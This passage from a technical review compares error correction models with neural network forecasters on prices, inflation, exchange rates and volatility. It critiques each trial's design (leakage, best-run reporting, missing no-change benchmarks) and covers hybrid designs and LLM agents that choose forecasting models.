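Neither SimpleTimeBench nor Jander and colleagues' experiments include two series with a long-run relation, so they provide only indirect evidence on error correction. The two-price system would test it directly. Five steps ahead, the lowest possible mean squared error from past retail prices alone is 8.49. A network whose error over many simulated pairs is clearly lower must be using the wholesale price, and one whose error is close to the ECM's 7.48 has learned nearly all there is to learn. Half of a gap in that system closes in only about three periods, so the test should also include systems with half-lives of 20 or 50 periods, where window length starts to matter.

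Jander and colleagues' method suggests a second check that needs no outcome data. The tester runs the model on any window of retail and wholesale prices, then runs it again with every retail price raised by 0.50. If the retail forecast also rises by 0.50 at every horizon, the model is not correcting retail prices for the wider gap. If the difference between the two forecasts shrinks as the horizon lengthens, the model is correcting toward some level. Raising the wholesale prices instead shows whether that level depends on them or only on the retail price's own past.

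## Direct contests between econometric models and neural forecasters

Such checks can show whether a network corrects retail prices toward wholesale prices, but to find out whether it forecasts better than an ECM, researchers have to run both on the same series. In three recent trials that include an ECM or a closely related model, an LSTM forecast better in two and had mixed results in the third, but all three trials have serious flaws. Trials against other simple models are better designed, and in those the networks mostly did as well as the simple models or worse.

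### American construction materials

Lyu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Framework for Construction Material Price Forecasting*, forecast quarterly price indexes for 32 groups of wood, plastic and composite building materials. Each index covers the 74 quarters from early 2007 to mid-2025, and the test uses the last ten. One version of each method used only the material's past prices, and another added outside indicators such as producer prices and housing starts. The table gives the median percentage error across the 32 groups.

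| Method | Past prices only | With outside indicators |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Transformer | 17.6% | 6.3% |
| ARIMA | 16.7% | 6.5% |
| VECM | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 25.5% | 22.8% |

The VECM was the only method that got worse with more information, probably because of how the researchers supplied that information. They compressed more than 200 indicators, including 145 producer price series, into ten principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the indicators that keep most of the variation. Each VECM then had 11 series, so with one lagged change, every equation had 11 short-run coefficients plus adjustment and seasonal terms, all estimated from about 64 quarters.

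Lyu and colleagues report no test of whether any material's price is cointegrated with these mixtures, although in their literature review they describe such tests as a requirement for a VECM. The price of framing lumber may well have a stable long-run relation with the producer price of lumber, but there is much less reason to expect one with a mixture that also contains glass, steel and semiconductors. A VECM with just the material and its closest producer price would have been a more natural benchmark.

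The forecasting conditions also differed. The LSTM forecast one quarter at a time, and after receiving each outcome it trained for up to 50 more passes through the data. Chronos-Bolt forecast over a ten-quarter horizon. The paper describes the VECM's errors as one quarter ahead, but a typical miss of 25% over one quarter suggests that the model was unstable or was forecasting much further ahead.

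The LSTM won with a separate network for each material. A single network trained on all the materials did worse, which the researchers attribute to differences between the materials. The separate networks' success is surprising because each had about 1.46 million weights and only 52 training examples. Eight training runs gave similar errors, so lucky starting weights do not explain it.

The LSTM's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. Adding a second layer raised its root mean squared error from 4.19 index points to 54.92, slightly worse than the VECM's 53.27. The error listed for the chosen settings in the tuning results is also 4.19, identical to the error reported for the test quarters. Lyu and colleagues say they chose the settings on earlier data, but the match suggests that the test quarters influenced the choice, which would make the 1.6% too optimistic. The LSTM probably did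 beat this VECM, since it was well ahead even when it used only past prices, but this VECM was a poor example of an error correction model.

### Inflation in Central and Eastern Europe

An autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model predicts a series from its own past and from current or past values of other series. The simplest version is

$$y_t = a + b\,y_{t-1} + g\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides turns it into an ECM with adjustment speed $1-b$:

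$$\Delta y_t = -(1-b)\left(y_{t-1} - \frac{a + g\,x_t}{1-b}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

Oancea, Simionescu and Pospisil (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Techniques Outperform Autoregressive Distributed Lag Models in Inflation Forecasting?*, fitted such models to quarterly Romanian consumer prices from 2006 to 2022. The most accurate one used an index of the sentiment in central bank reports as $x_t$. Its $b$ is 0.836, so 16.4% of the gap to the long-run level closes each quarter. With neutral sentiment, that level is 16.884/0.164, or about 103. The price index evidently compares prices with those a year earlier, so 103 means 3% inflation. The model's forecasts for the four quarters of 2023 were 114.2, 112.3, 110.8 and 109.7, each closing about a sixth of the remaining gap to 103.

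The average errors for 2023 depend on which inputs the models had:

| Inputs besides past prices | ARDL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 0.65% |
| Sentiment | 1.73% | 2.51% |
| Unemployment | 2.15% | 1.46% |
| Both | 1.81% | 1.12% |

The LSTM had a lower error in two of the three direct comparisons, and its best version had well under half the error of the best ARDL model. However, the ARDL model based each forecast on its own previous one, whereas the description of the test data suggests that the LSTM received the actual prices of the preceding quarters. The trial also included support vector regression, which can fit linear or curved relations. Tuning selected a linear version, which had an error of 0.91% using past prices alone, so most of the LSTM's advantage didn't require a nonlinear model.

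Oancea and colleagues then trained the models on monthly prices in ten countries up to December 2024 and forecast the first three months of 2025. The LSTM with past prices alone was more accurate than the ARDL model in five countries. With unemployment and a measure of economic sentiment added, the LSTM was less accurate than the ARDL model in seven. Averaged over the ten countries, the ARDL model's error was 1.04%, against 1.62% and 2.21% for the two LSTMs. Support vector regression was more accurate than the ARDL model and both LSTMs, with an error of 0.53% using past prices alone and 0.45% with unemployment added.

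Some of the LSTM's wins look like luck. The Romanian network had an error of 0.58% in the test months but 6.98% on its training data. Even at 12% annual inflation, prices rise only about 1% a month, so a no-change forecast would have fitted the training data far better than the network did.

The ARDL model's seven wins are not evidence for mean reversion either. When a model has several lags, its adjustment speed is 1 minus the sum of the coefficients on past prices. In the ten monthly equations, that sum lies between 0.998 and 1.005, so the models have practically no pull toward any level. The monthly trial therefore compares networks with a simple linear model of price changes.

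The paper also simulates 240 months of prices, 200 times for each of several scenarios, and includes a no-change forecast. These are average errors one month ahead:

| Simulated process | No-change | ARDL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, persistence 0.95 | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.472 |
| Linear, persistence 0.99 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.701 |
| Extra effect when sentiment is high | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.379 |
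| Lasting break in the level | 0.397 | 0.403 | 0.362 |

In the first two rows, reversion is slow and the LSTM is much worse than both simple forecasts. This fits the earlier evidence that networks need long records to learn simple linear patterns. The LSTM's win in the third row makes sense, because the ARDL model can't represent an effect that switches on at a threshold.

The fourth row is harder to believe. The break raised the log price level by only 0.08, compared with a typical monthly error of 0.40, and it hardly changed the other two forecasts. Something else must have reduced the LSTM's error from 0.472 to 0.362.

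The results for longer horizons are not usable as reported. With persistence of 0.95, shocks accumulate, so the best possible six-month forecast has an error about $\sqrt{1 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10}} \approx 2.2$ times the one-month error, or roughly 0.86. The paper reports 0.435 for the ARDL model, so the models evidently received prices from the months in between.

### The Indonesian rupiah

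Akbar (2026), in *What Drives the Indonesian Rupiah?*, uses 180 monthly observations from 2010 to 2024 to test for cointegration among the exchange rate against the dollar, inflation, interest rates, the money supply, the trade balance and foreign exchange reserves. Johansen's tests support one long-run relation among the six. In the VECM, 23.3% of any deviation from that relation closes each month, a half-life of about 2.6 months. The sample therefore covers nearly 70 half-lives, which by the standards of exchange rates is plenty of data for estimating the speed of adjustment.

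The LSTM was still the most accurate of four models on all three error measures, ahead of the VECM, support vector regression and a random forest. The comparison did not include a no-change forecast, which matters a lot for a currency. In the study of nine real exchange rates discussed earlier, models with an estimated speed of reversion did worse than the no-change forecast at horizons of up to two years, so a network could beat the VECM and still be no better than a no-change forecast.

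The VECM also fits suspiciously well, accounting for 31% of the monthly changes in the rupiah using only information from earlier months. If that held in new data, currency traders could easily profit from it, and their trading would presumably weaken the pattern. Between 2010 and 2024, the dollar rose from a low of about 8,500 rupiah to a high of about 16,400, while the money supply more than quadrupled. A long-run relation estimated from that period may not hold in later ones.

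These trials don't show how a network would compare with a well-specified ECM, built on a tested relation between two or three series, with a no-change forecast as a benchmark. There is better evidence for other kinds of built-in structure.

### American inflation, production and interest rates

Chen and Wang ran their own trial on monthly US data from 1960 to 2024, forecasting inflation, growth in industrial production and the federal funds rate 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They chose settings using data up to 2019 and tested on 2020–2024, refitting the models each December. The linear model was a LASSO regression, which penalizes the absolute size of its coefficients and so sets many to zero. They compared it with two small transformers, which had 2,908 and 2,628 weights. The second transformer grouped the input into 12-month patches and handled each series separately.

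The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points for the shortest and longest horizons. The last row averages the ratios to the no-change forecast over all three series and four horizons.

| Series and horizon | LASSO | Transformer without patches | Transformer with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 month | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 4.15 | 5.22 | 4.20 |
| Production growth, 1 month | 27.99 | 33.54 | 27.08 |
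| Production growth, 12 months | 11.17 | 29.28 | 11.06 |
| Interest rate, 1 month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Interest rate, 12 months | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.23 |
| Average relative to no-change | 0.795 | 0.926 | 0.987 |

LASSO was the most accurate on average, but each model was the most accurate in some comparisons. The patched transformer beat LASSO in seven of the eight comparisons for inflation and production. The other transformer was the most accurate for interest rates at 3, 6 and 12 months.

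Much of this pattern probably comes from one design choice. LASSO and the unpatched transformer forecast the change from the latest value and then add that value back, whereas the patched transformer forecasts the level directly. Interest rates usually stay close to where they were last month, so starting from the latest value helps a lot. Without that starting point, the patched transformer's one-month error was two and a half times as large.

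Production growth is the opposite case because one month's figure is a poor guide to growth a year later. Suppose annualized growth averages 2% but was −50% last month. A model that starts from the latest value then has to forecast a rise of about 52 percentage points, so it has to learn nearly complete mean reversion. LASSO evidently learned this and the unpatched transformer did not, although both had 60 years of monthly data. The patched transformer did as well as LASSO because it did not start from the latest value and so did not have to learn to offset it.

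The results shown include no VECM, and Chen and Wang do not test whether the differences are statistically significant. LASSO assumes linearity and shrinks its coefficients, but it imposes no long-run relation between the series. The trial therefore supports simple models on records of this length, but it doesn't show how including an equilibrium error would have affected the forecasts.

### Realized volatility

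Volatility is a better place to look for mean reversion, since markets tend to calm down after turbulent days, though slowly. Realized volatility measures how much a price moved during a day, using returns over short intervals such as five minutes. The standard forecasting model is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a linear regression on averages over the past day, week and month:

$$v_{t+1} = c + b_d\,v_t + b_w\,\bar v_t^{\,week} + b_m\,\bar v_t^{\,month} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

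If the three weights add up to less than 1, volatility returns to the level $c/(1-b_d-b_w-b_m)$. With daily, weekly and monthly weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.2 and a constant of 2, that level is 20. If volatility is 40 today and averaged 30 over the week and 25 over the month, the forecast for tomorrow is 31.5. The weekly and monthly averages keep the forecast from dropping back to 20 too fast.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* compares nine foundation models with eight econometric ones on 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The stocks have 2,786 trading days each, from 2015 to early 2026, and the currencies and futures have up to about 4,200. The foundation models were not trained on these series. The strongest benchmark was Log-HAR, which applies the HAR regression to the logarithm of volatility.

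Six of the nine foundation models did not beat Log-HAR at any of the three horizons (one, five and 22 days). TTM, which has fewer than a million weights, beat it at all three. At one day, TTM's loss was 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's, while the worst foundation model's was 53.5% higher. Sundial, about 150 times the size of TTM, matched Log-HAR at one day and did worse at five and 22 days.

TTM's small lead in one-day and five-day forecasts disappeared when the researcher adjusted the average level of every model's forecasts. TTM therefore seems to have been better at predicting the average level of volatility, but not clearly better at predicting its rises and falls. For an investor who adjusts holdings to keep volatility constant, the lead was worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs.

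The ranking also depends on the loss. The main measure, QLIKE, compares the actual variance $v$ with the forecast $f$:

$$\frac{v}{f} - \log\frac{v}{f} - 1$$

The QLIKE loss is 0.31 when the outcome is twice the forecast and 0.19 when it is half the forecast. It therefore penalizes underestimates more, which suits a risk manager. Several foundation models beat Log-HAR on mean squared error but not on QLIKE because they tended to forecast lower variances.

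Networks trained on volatility data may do better. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Christensen and colleagues in which machine learning methods beat the HAR family, most clearly at longer horizons, because their forecasts were more persistent. It also cites Branco and colleagues (2024), who found simple linear models hard to beat after allowing for the number of models tested. Overall, a regression with four coefficients is about as good as the best pretrained network here. TTM's near tie is still impressive because it had never been trained on the assets it was forecasting.

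### The S&P 500 and the no-change forecast

A network can also lose to a simple rule when the series has no mean reversion. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500. They trained on about 3,840 days from 2006 to 2021 and tested on the following 966. The inputs included the latest close, expected volatility, interest rates, unemployment and measures of price momentum. They tried 24 network designs and trained each 30 times.

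| Forecast | Root mean squared error (index points) |
|---|---|
| No-change | 53.16 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 |
| Best linear regression (LASSO) | 54.63 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 54.83 |

None of the designs beat the no-change forecast on average. Combining ten training runs of a network into one forecast lowered the error to 53.71 for the plain network and 53.90 for the LSTM. Neither error differs significantly from that of the no-change forecast.

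A stock index is close to a random walk from one day to the next, so the no-change forecast is close to the best possible one. The networks did slightly worse because estimating their weights added error and there was almost nothing to predict, and the linear regressions did worse for the same reason. The no-change forecast beat the LSTM without predicting any mean reversion, so its lower error is not evidence that the LSTM missed some. A mean-reverting model would have to beat both the network and the no-change forecast to show that built-in reversion helps.

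### Faults that decide the results

Leaving out the no-change forecast can make a failed model look successful. In the S&P 500 trial, both of the best networks beat every linear regression, so without the no-change forecast in the first row of the table above, deep learning would appear to have a small advantage.

Information from the test period can also leak into a study's results. Sitaula and Opitz describe studies that smooth the price series, including the outcomes used for scoring. This can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 index points without improving the forecasts of actual prices. They estimate that smoothing the outcomes and reporting only the best training run can together reduce the reported error from about 55 points to about 34, making it look a third lower than the no-change forecast's.

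Outside indicators are another source of leakage. Lyu and colleagues matched theirs to calendar quarters without checking whether statistical agencies had published the figures by the forecast date. The LSTM's error fell by four-fifths when these indicators were added, so even a modest leak could matter.

Networks start from random weights, so their errors vary from one training run to the next. The best LSTM in the S&P 500 trial had an average error of 54.06 across 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of the 30 runs should be about two standard deviations below the average, at 52.9. Reporting only that run would make the LSTM appear to beat the no-change forecast. Training a network only once is less biased than picking the best run, but it is still unreliable, as one plain recurrent network with 150 units had a standard deviation of 7.06.

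Unequal tuning is a common problem too. For construction materials, Lyu and colleagues varied the LSTM's depth, width, input length, training time and safeguards against overfitting, but used one form of ARIMA for every material, whether or not it had a seasonal pattern. More tuning doesn't always produce better forecasts, however. Chen and Wang compared 192 versions of their patched transformer and only nine of LASSO, and LASSO still did better on average.

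A short test provides less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. In the monthly inflation trial, the ARDL model's root mean squared error for Bulgaria was 2.005 and its mean absolute error was 2.004. These are so close only if all three monthly errors were nearly the same size, so the three months amount to little more than one observation. The construction trial has 330 forecast errors for the LSTM and ARIMA, but they come from the same ten quarters. The LSTM's lead over ARIMA is less certain once the researchers allow for shocks that affected many materials at once.

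The results also depend on which years are tested. When Chen and Wang dropped 2020 from the test, the patched transformer went from 1% better than the no-change forecast to 5% worse, while the unpatched one improved from 7% to 10% better. Chen and Wang designed the patched version after seeing the 2020–2024 results, so that period was no longer an independent test of it.

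## Models that combine a long-run relation with a neural network

As Chen and Wang suggest, forecasters can combine an ECM with a neural network by fixing what they know, such as the long-run relation between two prices, and letting the network learn the rest. There are four main ways to do this, and a false long-run relation does more harm in some than in others. The best-known hybrid forecaster, however, contains no long-run relation.

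### Smyl's winning M4 entry

The 2018 M4 competition compared forecasting methods on 100,000 series. According to Uber, pure machine learning methods did worse than standard ones such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. A hybrid method by Slawek Smyl, a researcher at Uber, won by a solid margin. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes it as combining a standard exponential smoothing model with an LSTM in a common framework.

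Mvubu, Kabuga and colleagues (2020), in *On Error Correction Neural Networks for Economic Forecasting*, give a simplified version without seasonality. A fixed formula tracks the level of the series:

$$l_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}$$

The network receives $\ln(y_t/l_t)$, the series relative to its level, and produces an output $O_t$. The forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = l_t\, e^{O_t}$$

If the smoothed level is 100 and the network outputs 0.03, the forecast is about 103. If the network outputs zero, the forecast is the smoothed level, which is close to the no-change forecast. The network therefore starts from a benchmark that is hard to beat and has to learn only the departures from it.

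The two parts can also adapt to each other. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020) train the smoothing formula and the LSTM together in a related model for electricity demand, described in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*.

Smyl's win is good evidence for giving a network a statistical starting point, but not for error correction, because the level $l_t$ simply follows the series and the formula uses no second series. Later models have also overtaken the entry, which Codesota's benchmark listing *ES-RNN* ranks 12th or 13th of 13 models on the M4 accuracy measures.

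### The equilibrium error as an input

The simplest way to add a long-run relation is to estimate it first and give the network the resulting gap:

$$\Delta\hat y_{t+1} = F_\theta(\Delta y_t, \Delta x_t, \dots, z_t), \qquad z_t = y_t - c - \beta x_t$$

This restores the information that differencing and rescaling remove, as long as the researcher does not also rescale $z_t$ within each window. *ECTTDNN* (Das, Lama and Jha, 2021) provides software that feeds information from the cointegrating relation to a network in this way.

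If the long-run relation is false, the gap $z_t$ wanders instead of returning to a fixed level. With enough data, the network can learn to ignore the gap, just as an ECM's estimated adjustment speed can fall to zero. But in a short record, a wandering gap often looks mean-reverting, so either model may learn a correction that doesn't exist. The gap may later drift outside the range of the training data, where the network's response is unpredictable. If the relation was true but its level has shifted, the network keeps correcting toward the old level unless it has learned to recognize gaps that no longer close.

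*Deep learning-based pairs trading* (2026) shows how a network can be trained on a doubtful long-run relation. It tests the daily prices of five cryptocurrencies from 2018 to 2025 for cointegration, then trains networks to forecast the resulting spread. The test strongly supports a long-run relation, but USDT dominates it with a coefficient of −270.9, while the other four coefficients are relatively small.

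USDT is pegged to the dollar, so its price is roughly stationary by itself. Johansen's test counts a stationary series as a long-run relation, so the result may reflect the peg rather than any link between the currencies. The spread also fell steadily from 2018 to the end of 2021, which is a bad sign for a trader betting on reversion.

The best forecaster, a weighted combination of an LSTM and a feed-forward network, had a root mean squared error of 0.110. The paper compares it only with its two components, so the result doesn't show whether a linear model would have forecast the spread as well.

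### The VECM's form with learned terms

A researcher can instead keep the structure of an ECM and replace some of its linear terms with networks. Fang and Yang (2023), in *A Neural Learning Approach for a Data-Driven Nonlinear Error Correction Model*, replace only the response to the gap:

$$\Delta y_t = a + g(z_{t-1}) + b_1\,\Delta x_t + b_2\,\Delta y_{t-1} + b_3\,\Delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

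In a linear ECM, $g(z)$ is $-\lambda z$. Here a network learns the shape of $g$, so it could learn the band in the grain example, where small gaps stay open and large ones shrink. The other coefficients can still be interpreted, and a plot of $g$ shows how strongly the model corrects gaps of each size.

Fang and Yang applied this to daily gold prices and the US dollar index in 2021 and found that it fit significantly better than a linear ECM. A better fit is not yet evidence of better forecasts, and the equation also uses $\Delta x_t$, the same day's change in the dollar, which a forecaster would not know in advance.

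If the relation is false, the damage depends on the shape of $g$ beyond the training data. A linear ECM's mistaken correction grows in proportion to the gap. A learned $g$ might level off, which would limit the damage, or become steeper, which would increase it.

Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Parallel Extraction of Long-Term Trends*, go further and replace every term. Their model, PFNet, starts from the VECM's split between levels and changes:

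$$\Delta\hat y_{t+h} = C(\Delta y_t, \Delta y_{t-1}, \dots) + M(y_t), \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \hat y_{t+h-1} + \Delta\hat y_{t+h}$$

$C$ is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, and $M$ is a feed-forward network. Another convolutional network forecasts $\hat y_{t+h-1}$ from past levels.

In a VECM, the level term is $\alpha\beta' y_t$, which responds only to a few equilibrium errors. In PFNet, $M$ can be any function of the levels, so the model has the VECM's structure without its long-run relation. This avoids the risk of assuming a false relation, but nothing in the model stops the forecasts of the different series from drifting apart.

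The model also predicts most of any correction without $M$. At the Polish adjustment speed of 8% a week, about 85% of a gap should close within 23 weeks and another 1.2% in week 24. In a 24-week forecast, the network for past levels would have to predict the 85%, while $C$ and $M$ would predict only the 1.2%.

Zhou and colleagues tested PFNet on household energy use, share prices and the daily exchange rates of eight countries. The table gives relative squared errors for the exchange rates.

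| Days ahead | VAR | Best rival network | PFNet without $M$ | PFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0186 | 0.0172 | 0.0168 | 0.0156 |
| 6 | 0.0262 | 0.0253 | 0.0234 | 0.0229 |
| 12 | 0.0370 | 0.0345 | 0.0336 | 0.0332 |
| 24 | 0.0505 | 0.0447 | 0.0449 | 0.0437 |

PFNet's errors were 10% to 16% below the VAR's. Adding $M$ reduced PFNet's errors by 7% three days ahead and by 1% to 3% at longer horizons. That gain is weak evidence of error correction because the version without $M$ still received past levels through the other network. The comparison also lacks a VECM and a no-change forecast.

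*TimeBridge* (2024) goes furthest in this direction, with a layer called "Cointegrated Attention" that is meant to discover long-run relations from the data. The layer is ordinary attention across series, and its equations don't require any combination of the series to be stationary, so a high attention weight is not evidence of cointegration.

### A network trained on the VECM's residuals

Another approach is to fit the VECM first and train a network to predict what it misses:

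$$\hat y_{t+1} = \hat y^{\,VECM}_{t+1} + N_\theta(e_t, e_{t-1}, \dots)$$

Here $e_t$ is the VECM's one-step forecast error. Linear terms handle the long-run relation, and the network handles any nonlinear pattern left over.

In *Comparative multivariate forecast performance for the G7 Stock Markets*, Mendes, Ferreira and Mendes (2020) fitted a VECM to weekly data on the Dow Jones, the Nasdaq, the S&P 500 and the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1971 to May 2013. They ran its forecasts through April 2020 without updating the model, then corrected them with an LSTM trained on the residuals.

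The combined forecast of the S&P 500 had an average error of 28.2%. Within the training period, the VECM's average errors were only 0.9% to 2.2%, depending on the series. Mendes and colleagues report that the LSTM added some movement to the forecast but couldn't correct such a large shift.

The LSTM was trained on small one-week errors but then had to correct errors that had built up over six or seven years. The VECM was also doubtful. Unless one of its four series is stationary by itself, its three long-run relations imply that share prices and the Treasury bill rate share a single trend, which there is little reason to expect.

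This design makes a false long-run relation especially hard to correct. Least squares produces residuals that average zero and are uncorrelated with the gap in the training data, so if the relation only seemed to hold there, the residuals contain no linear sign of the mistake. When the relation later fails, the errors keep the same sign for a long time, a pattern that was probably absent from the network's training data.

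*Multivariate forecast for the G7 stock markets*, a follow-up talk by Mendes, Mendes and colleagues (2021), reports errors of around 4% with a "windowed" VECM on data from 2018 to 2021. This figure is hard to judge because the abstract gives no forecast horizon. For comparison, the no-change forecast in the S&P 500 trial described earlier had a typical next-day error of about 1% of the index.

### Does the residual contain anything a network can learn?

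Residual hybrids assume that removing the structured part of a series makes the rest easier to learn. In *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the volatility of three American index funds and two stocks. They used hourly prices from January 2020 to January 2023, about 4,600 observations per asset. The target, forecast one step ahead, is the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared returns.

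The linear first stage resembles the HAR regression and uses the latest value and averages over three and six observations as inputs. Lian and colleagues compared it with an LSTM trained on volatility itself and with a hybrid whose LSTM received only the regression's residuals. They estimated the models on the first 60% of the data and updated them every six observations. The table gives averages over the five assets.

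| Model | Mean squared error | Improvement on no-change | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.585 | −78% | 159 |
| HAR-style regression | 0.305 | 7% | 3 |
| HAR-style regression plus LSTM | 0.359 | −10% | 353 |
| LSTM alone | 0.265 | 19% | 336 |

The regression worked well as a filter. Its residuals in the training data had about 82% less variance than the original series, and neighboring residuals were almost uncorrelated. Yet adding the LSTM raised the regression's error by 18%. The error rose significantly for all five assets and exceeded that of the no-change forecast.

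The algebra shows why smaller residuals are not enough. If $e$ is the regression's error and $\hat e$ the network's correction, the hybrid's mean squared error is

$$E(e-\hat e)^2 = E(e^2) - 2E(e\hat e) + E(\hat e^2)$$

The correction helps only if $E(e\hat e)$ is more than half of $E(\hat e^2)$. If the residual is unpredictable, any nonzero correction makes the forecast worse on average. The network may therefore be unable to improve the forecast even when the first stage leaves a very small residual.

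In this case, however, errors six observations apart still had a correlation of −0.37. The target probably explains much of this, because it is a sum over six observations, so a large return raises it when entering the sum and lowers it when leaving. A simple linear correction based on the error six observations earlier could have reduced the mean squared error by about $0.37^2$, or 14%, to 0.263, which is practically the same as for the LSTM alone.

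The hybrid's LSTM missed this pattern. Lian and colleagues tried input lengths of 5, 10 and 20 residuals, but their selection rule led them to use 5, which is just too short to include the relevant error. Their experiment therefore shows that a residual network can make forecasts worse even when the residual is partly predictable, so the worse forecasts aren't evidence that the regression had captured all the predictable structure.

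The comparison between the two LSTMs is also specific to this target. Consecutive targets share five of their six returns, which creates patterns an LSTM can learn from the raw series. Lian and colleagues also chose the network settings on the test period, which favors both LSTMs over the regression, so the hybrid failed despite an advantage. A hybrid that also received the original volatility series might do better, and Smyl's method trains both parts together, which avoids giving the network only residuals.

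### A penalty for leaving the relation

The last design leaves the network's structure alone and changes what training rewards. One version adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h})^2 + \kappa\left(\hat z_{t+h} - (1-\lambda)^h z_t\right)^2$$

Here $\hat z_{t+h}$ is the gap implied by the network's forecasts, and $(1-\lambda)^h z_t$ is the gap an ECM without short-run terms would forecast. Penalizing $\hat z_{t+h}$ itself would wrongly push the network to forecast that every gap closes immediately.

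The weight $\kappa$ sets how far the relation overrides the data. For a given forecast of the wholesale price, suppose the data alone would lead the network to forecast a retail price of $m$, and the relation implies $g$. The total is smallest at

$$\hat y = \frac{m + \kappa g}{1+\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.25$, the forecast moves a fifth of the way from $m$ to $g$. If the usual markup has risen by 0.50 złoty and the network has learned this from the data, its long-horizon forecasts are still 0.10 złoty too low, compared with 0.50 for a VECM that uses the old markup. More data does not remove this error, because the penalty applies to each new observation as well, but testing several values of $\kappa$ on recent data could reduce it.

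*ARTEMIS* (Ray, 2026) applies a similar idea to financial markets. One penalty reduces the network's tendency to imply riskless profits, and another keeps the expected return per unit of risk within realistic limits. These penalties restrict expected returns but do not tie two prices together, so the results are only indirectly relevant to cointegration.

On a simulated market crash, ARTEMIS predicted the direction of movement correctly 64.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.3% without the riskless-profit penalty and to 41.8% with neither penalty. The last figure is odd, since reversing every prediction would give 58.2%. The penalties may therefore have stabilized training as well as adding economic knowledge. On real data from the trading firm Optiver, the full model's accuracy was 45.8%, lower than that of most of its rivals.

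### Networks that correct their own forecast errors

Some networks described as "error-correcting" use past forecast errors instead of equilibrium errors. Mvubu and colleagues feed the latest forecast error back into a recurrent network:

$$s_t = \tanh\left(A s_{t-1} + B x_{t-1} + D\tanh(\hat y_{t-1} - y_{t-1})\right), \qquad \hat y_t = C s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state, $x_{t-1}$ is the latest input, and $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ hold the learned weights. The model uses the error as a clue to influences missing from the inputs. On the Dow Jones index, the model's average error was 1.0%, against 2.2% for an LSTM and 3.3% for a plain recurrent network. A no-change forecast might have done as well, since the index usually moves by less than 1% a day, but the comparison didn't include one.

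Nguyen and colleagues built a corrector that splits another network's forecast into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder and learns a correction for each. It reduced mean squared error by an average of 2.3% on seven common benchmarks and by 10% on three further datasets. On exchange rates, it lowered one forecaster's error by 5% but raised another's by 8%.

These gains are not evidence about long-run relations, because both methods can improve forecasts of a single series, which has no equilibrium error. Neither paper tests whether the networks respond to a gap between series. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the corrector mainly restores regular swings that the original forecaster had flattened over long horizons.

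### Agents that choose the model

A language model can also supply the structure by examining the data and choosing which models to fit. *TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that cleans a series, plots it, selects candidate models such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, tunes them on held-out data and combines the best. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the agent's average error was 10.4% lower than the statistical baselines' and 38.2% lower than that of language models asked for forecasts directly.

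Much of the gain came from preparing the data. Without the cleaning step, the mean absolute error rose by an average of 41.8%. At short horizons, plain linear regression sometimes matched or slightly beat the agent. The agent handles only one series at a time, so it can't choose an ECM that links two prices.

*Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* (2025) describes an agent that models several series at once. The agent's root mean squared error was up to 30% lower than one rival agent's and 15% to 40% lower than another's. But it chooses among four neural networks and the linear model DLinear, so it cannot select a VECM either.

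Agents like these can also be unreliable. In *TemporalBench* (2026), Zhao and colleagues' agent, running on the language model Qwen-Plus, had success rates from 0% to 83%, depending on the task and dataset. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4o or Qwen-Plus, so these results are weak evidence of what an agent could do now.

Cointegration tests often miss slow error correction in short records. An agent could have an advantage over these tests because it could use background knowledge of how filling stations set prices to include the relation anyway. A researcher could test this by giving the agent the same pair of cointegrated series with and without the labels "retail gasoline" and "wholesale gasoline". Putting those labels on two unrelated random walks would then show whether the agent also includes a relation when none exists.
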